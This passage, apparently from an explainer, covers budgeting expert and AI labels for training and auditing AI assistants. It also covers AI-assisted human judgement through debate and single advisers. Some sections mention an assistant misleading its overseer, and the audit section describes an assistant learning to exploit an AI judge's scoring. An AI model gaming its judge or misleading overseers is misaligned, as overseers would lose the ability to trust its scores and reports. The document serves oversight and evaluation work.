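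The experiment made the task easier than it would be in practice. Xu and colleagues believed that many of the original human labels were wrong, so they trained a reward model on all of them, reversed the labels it disagreed with (25% for dialogue and 20% for summaries), and treated the result as correct. The "human" labels were therefore unusually consistent with what a reward model can learn. Real experts would probably disagree with the model more often, including when the experts were right.

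Selection also misses a judge's consistent errors, because these labels fit the judge's usual pattern, so the reward model's scores agree with them and nobody checks them. Routing by disagreement between judges similarly misses errors that all the judges share. Kohli's nine AI judges were sometimes unanimously wrong.

To measure quality without this blind spot, a developer can check doubtful outputs more often, provided that every output has some chance of being checked. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, give each output the score

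judge's score + (expert's score − judge's score) / probability of a check,

leaving out the second term if no expert checks it. An output with a 10% chance of a check therefore counts ten times if an expert finds an error in it, which makes up for similar errors that nobody checked. In one test, this method needed only about 40% of the usual budget to estimate how often people would prefer GPT-4 to Claude 2.1 with a given accuracy. The "expert" was a panel of ten verdicts from Gemini 1.5 Flash, however, and the cheap judge had learned to imitate such verdicts. With human labels on a question-answering task, choosing what to check was only slightly better than checking at random, because the judge's confidence was a poor guide to its errors.

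Companies can also build routing into everyday labelling. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a system for an online retailer that decides whether a model should label an item immediately, reason about it first, or leave it to a person. The study treats the human reviewers' labels as correct, but acknowledges that reviewers can be inconsistent, especially on subjective rules.

### Making human judgement go further

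AI systems can also help people judge. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) gave people the items on which an AI rater had low confidence. The rater was more accurate when it was more confident, and it was confident about most items, so people had relatively few to judge. The study then compared people using one of nine versions of an AI assistant with a group that had no assistant. But an assistant built on the same model as the rater would be least reliable on the items where people need help.

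Help from a single AI adviser can make people's judgements worse. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 after hearing one AI adviser or a debate between AI systems. Among people whose views matched the scientific consensus, the single adviser lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%, while debate raised it from 64.2% to 71.1%.

These changes greatly affect how much a label is worth. If the mistakes were random, the noise discount of (1 − 2e)² would make a judgement after debate worth about 2.2 unassisted judgements, and a judgement after hearing a single adviser worth about a fifth of an unassisted one. People's mistakes about COVID-19 are unlikely to be random, so these figures are only a rough guide, but a debate that costs a few cents could be good value compared with an expert's fee.

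More capable advisers do not necessarily solve the problem. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment by Khan and colleagues in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result. Advisers in such experiments typically have to argue for the wrong answer half the time. This is harsher than ordinary use, but it is a reasonable test of an assistant that might be misleading its overseer.

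A developer could try to save more money by having a cheap AI model judge the debate, but the most recent evidence is discouraging. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared several arrangements for human judges, including debates, a single adviser and group discussions, and reached the conclusion in its title. Debate may therefore make each hour of human judgement more valuable without removing the need for human judges.

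### Dividing one budget

Suppose a developer has $60,000 to train an assistant on one kind of task. An expert label costs $50 and an AI label costs $0.10. As in the first example, the AI judge disagrees with experts on 14% of items, and the experts' yes-or-no verdicts have a variance of 0.249.

The developer first sets aside $20,000 for an audit, in which experts check 400 answers from the finished assistant. To divide the other $40,000, it can use a formula from *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* for the share of AI-labelled items that experts should also label:

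share = √[(AI price / expert price) × D / (V − D)],

where D is the average squared difference between the judge's and experts' scores, and V is the variance of the experts' scores. For yes-or-no verdicts, D is the rate of disagreement, so

share = √[0.002 × 0.14 / 0.109] ≈ 0.051.

Experts should label about one item in 20.

| Purpose | Labels | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels for training | 15,000 | $1,500 |
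| Expert labels on 770 of the same items | 770 | $38,500 |
| Expert audit of the finished assistant | 400 | $20,000 |

AI supplies 93% of the labels for 2.5% of the money. Together, the labels in the first two rows estimate an average as accurately as about 1,300 expert labels, which would cost $66,000. The saving is more than the cost of the audit. The formula minimises the error in an average score, so it is only a starting point for training. The developer might need more expert labels if the assistant changes a lot.

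The audit can show whether the assistant has learned to exploit the judge. The AI judge scores the same 400 answers for another $40, and the developer compares its bias now with its bias before training. If the judge was 6 points too generous before and is 15 points too generous now, the assistant has probably learned to write answers that mislead it. With these sample sizes, an increase of about 5 points would be distinguishable from chance.

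This works only if the developer doesn't use the audit labels to train the assistant or to choose between versions of it. If the developer sees a poor result, changes the training, and checks the new assistant against the same questions and expert verdicts, those labels have become training data. The developer then needs a new audit, and should set aside money for one in advance.

The right size for an audit depends on the failure rate the developer wants to rule out. If experts find no serious failures in m randomly chosen answers, the true rate is below about 3/m with 95% confidence.

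| Answers checked | Cost | Margin if 90% are acceptable (points) | Highest plausible failure rate if experts find none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $5,000 | ±5.9 | 3% |
| 400 | $20,000 | ±2.9 | 0.75% |
| 1,600 | $80,000 | ±1.5 | 0.19% |
| 6,400 | $320,000 | ±0.7 | 0.05% |

An audit of 400 answers is thus large enough to measure ordinary quality but too small to rule out rare dangers. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, the experts will most likely see none. They would find more by using half of their 400 checks on answers that an AI judge has flagged. If about 4% of the flags are correct, as in the earlier example of dangerous outputs, those 200 answers would include eight or nine dangerous ones. The other 200 checks should go to randomly chosen unflagged answers. To show by random checks alone that fewer than one answer in 10,000 is dangerous, experts would have to check about 30,000 answers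 and find no dangerous ones, which would cost $1.5 million.
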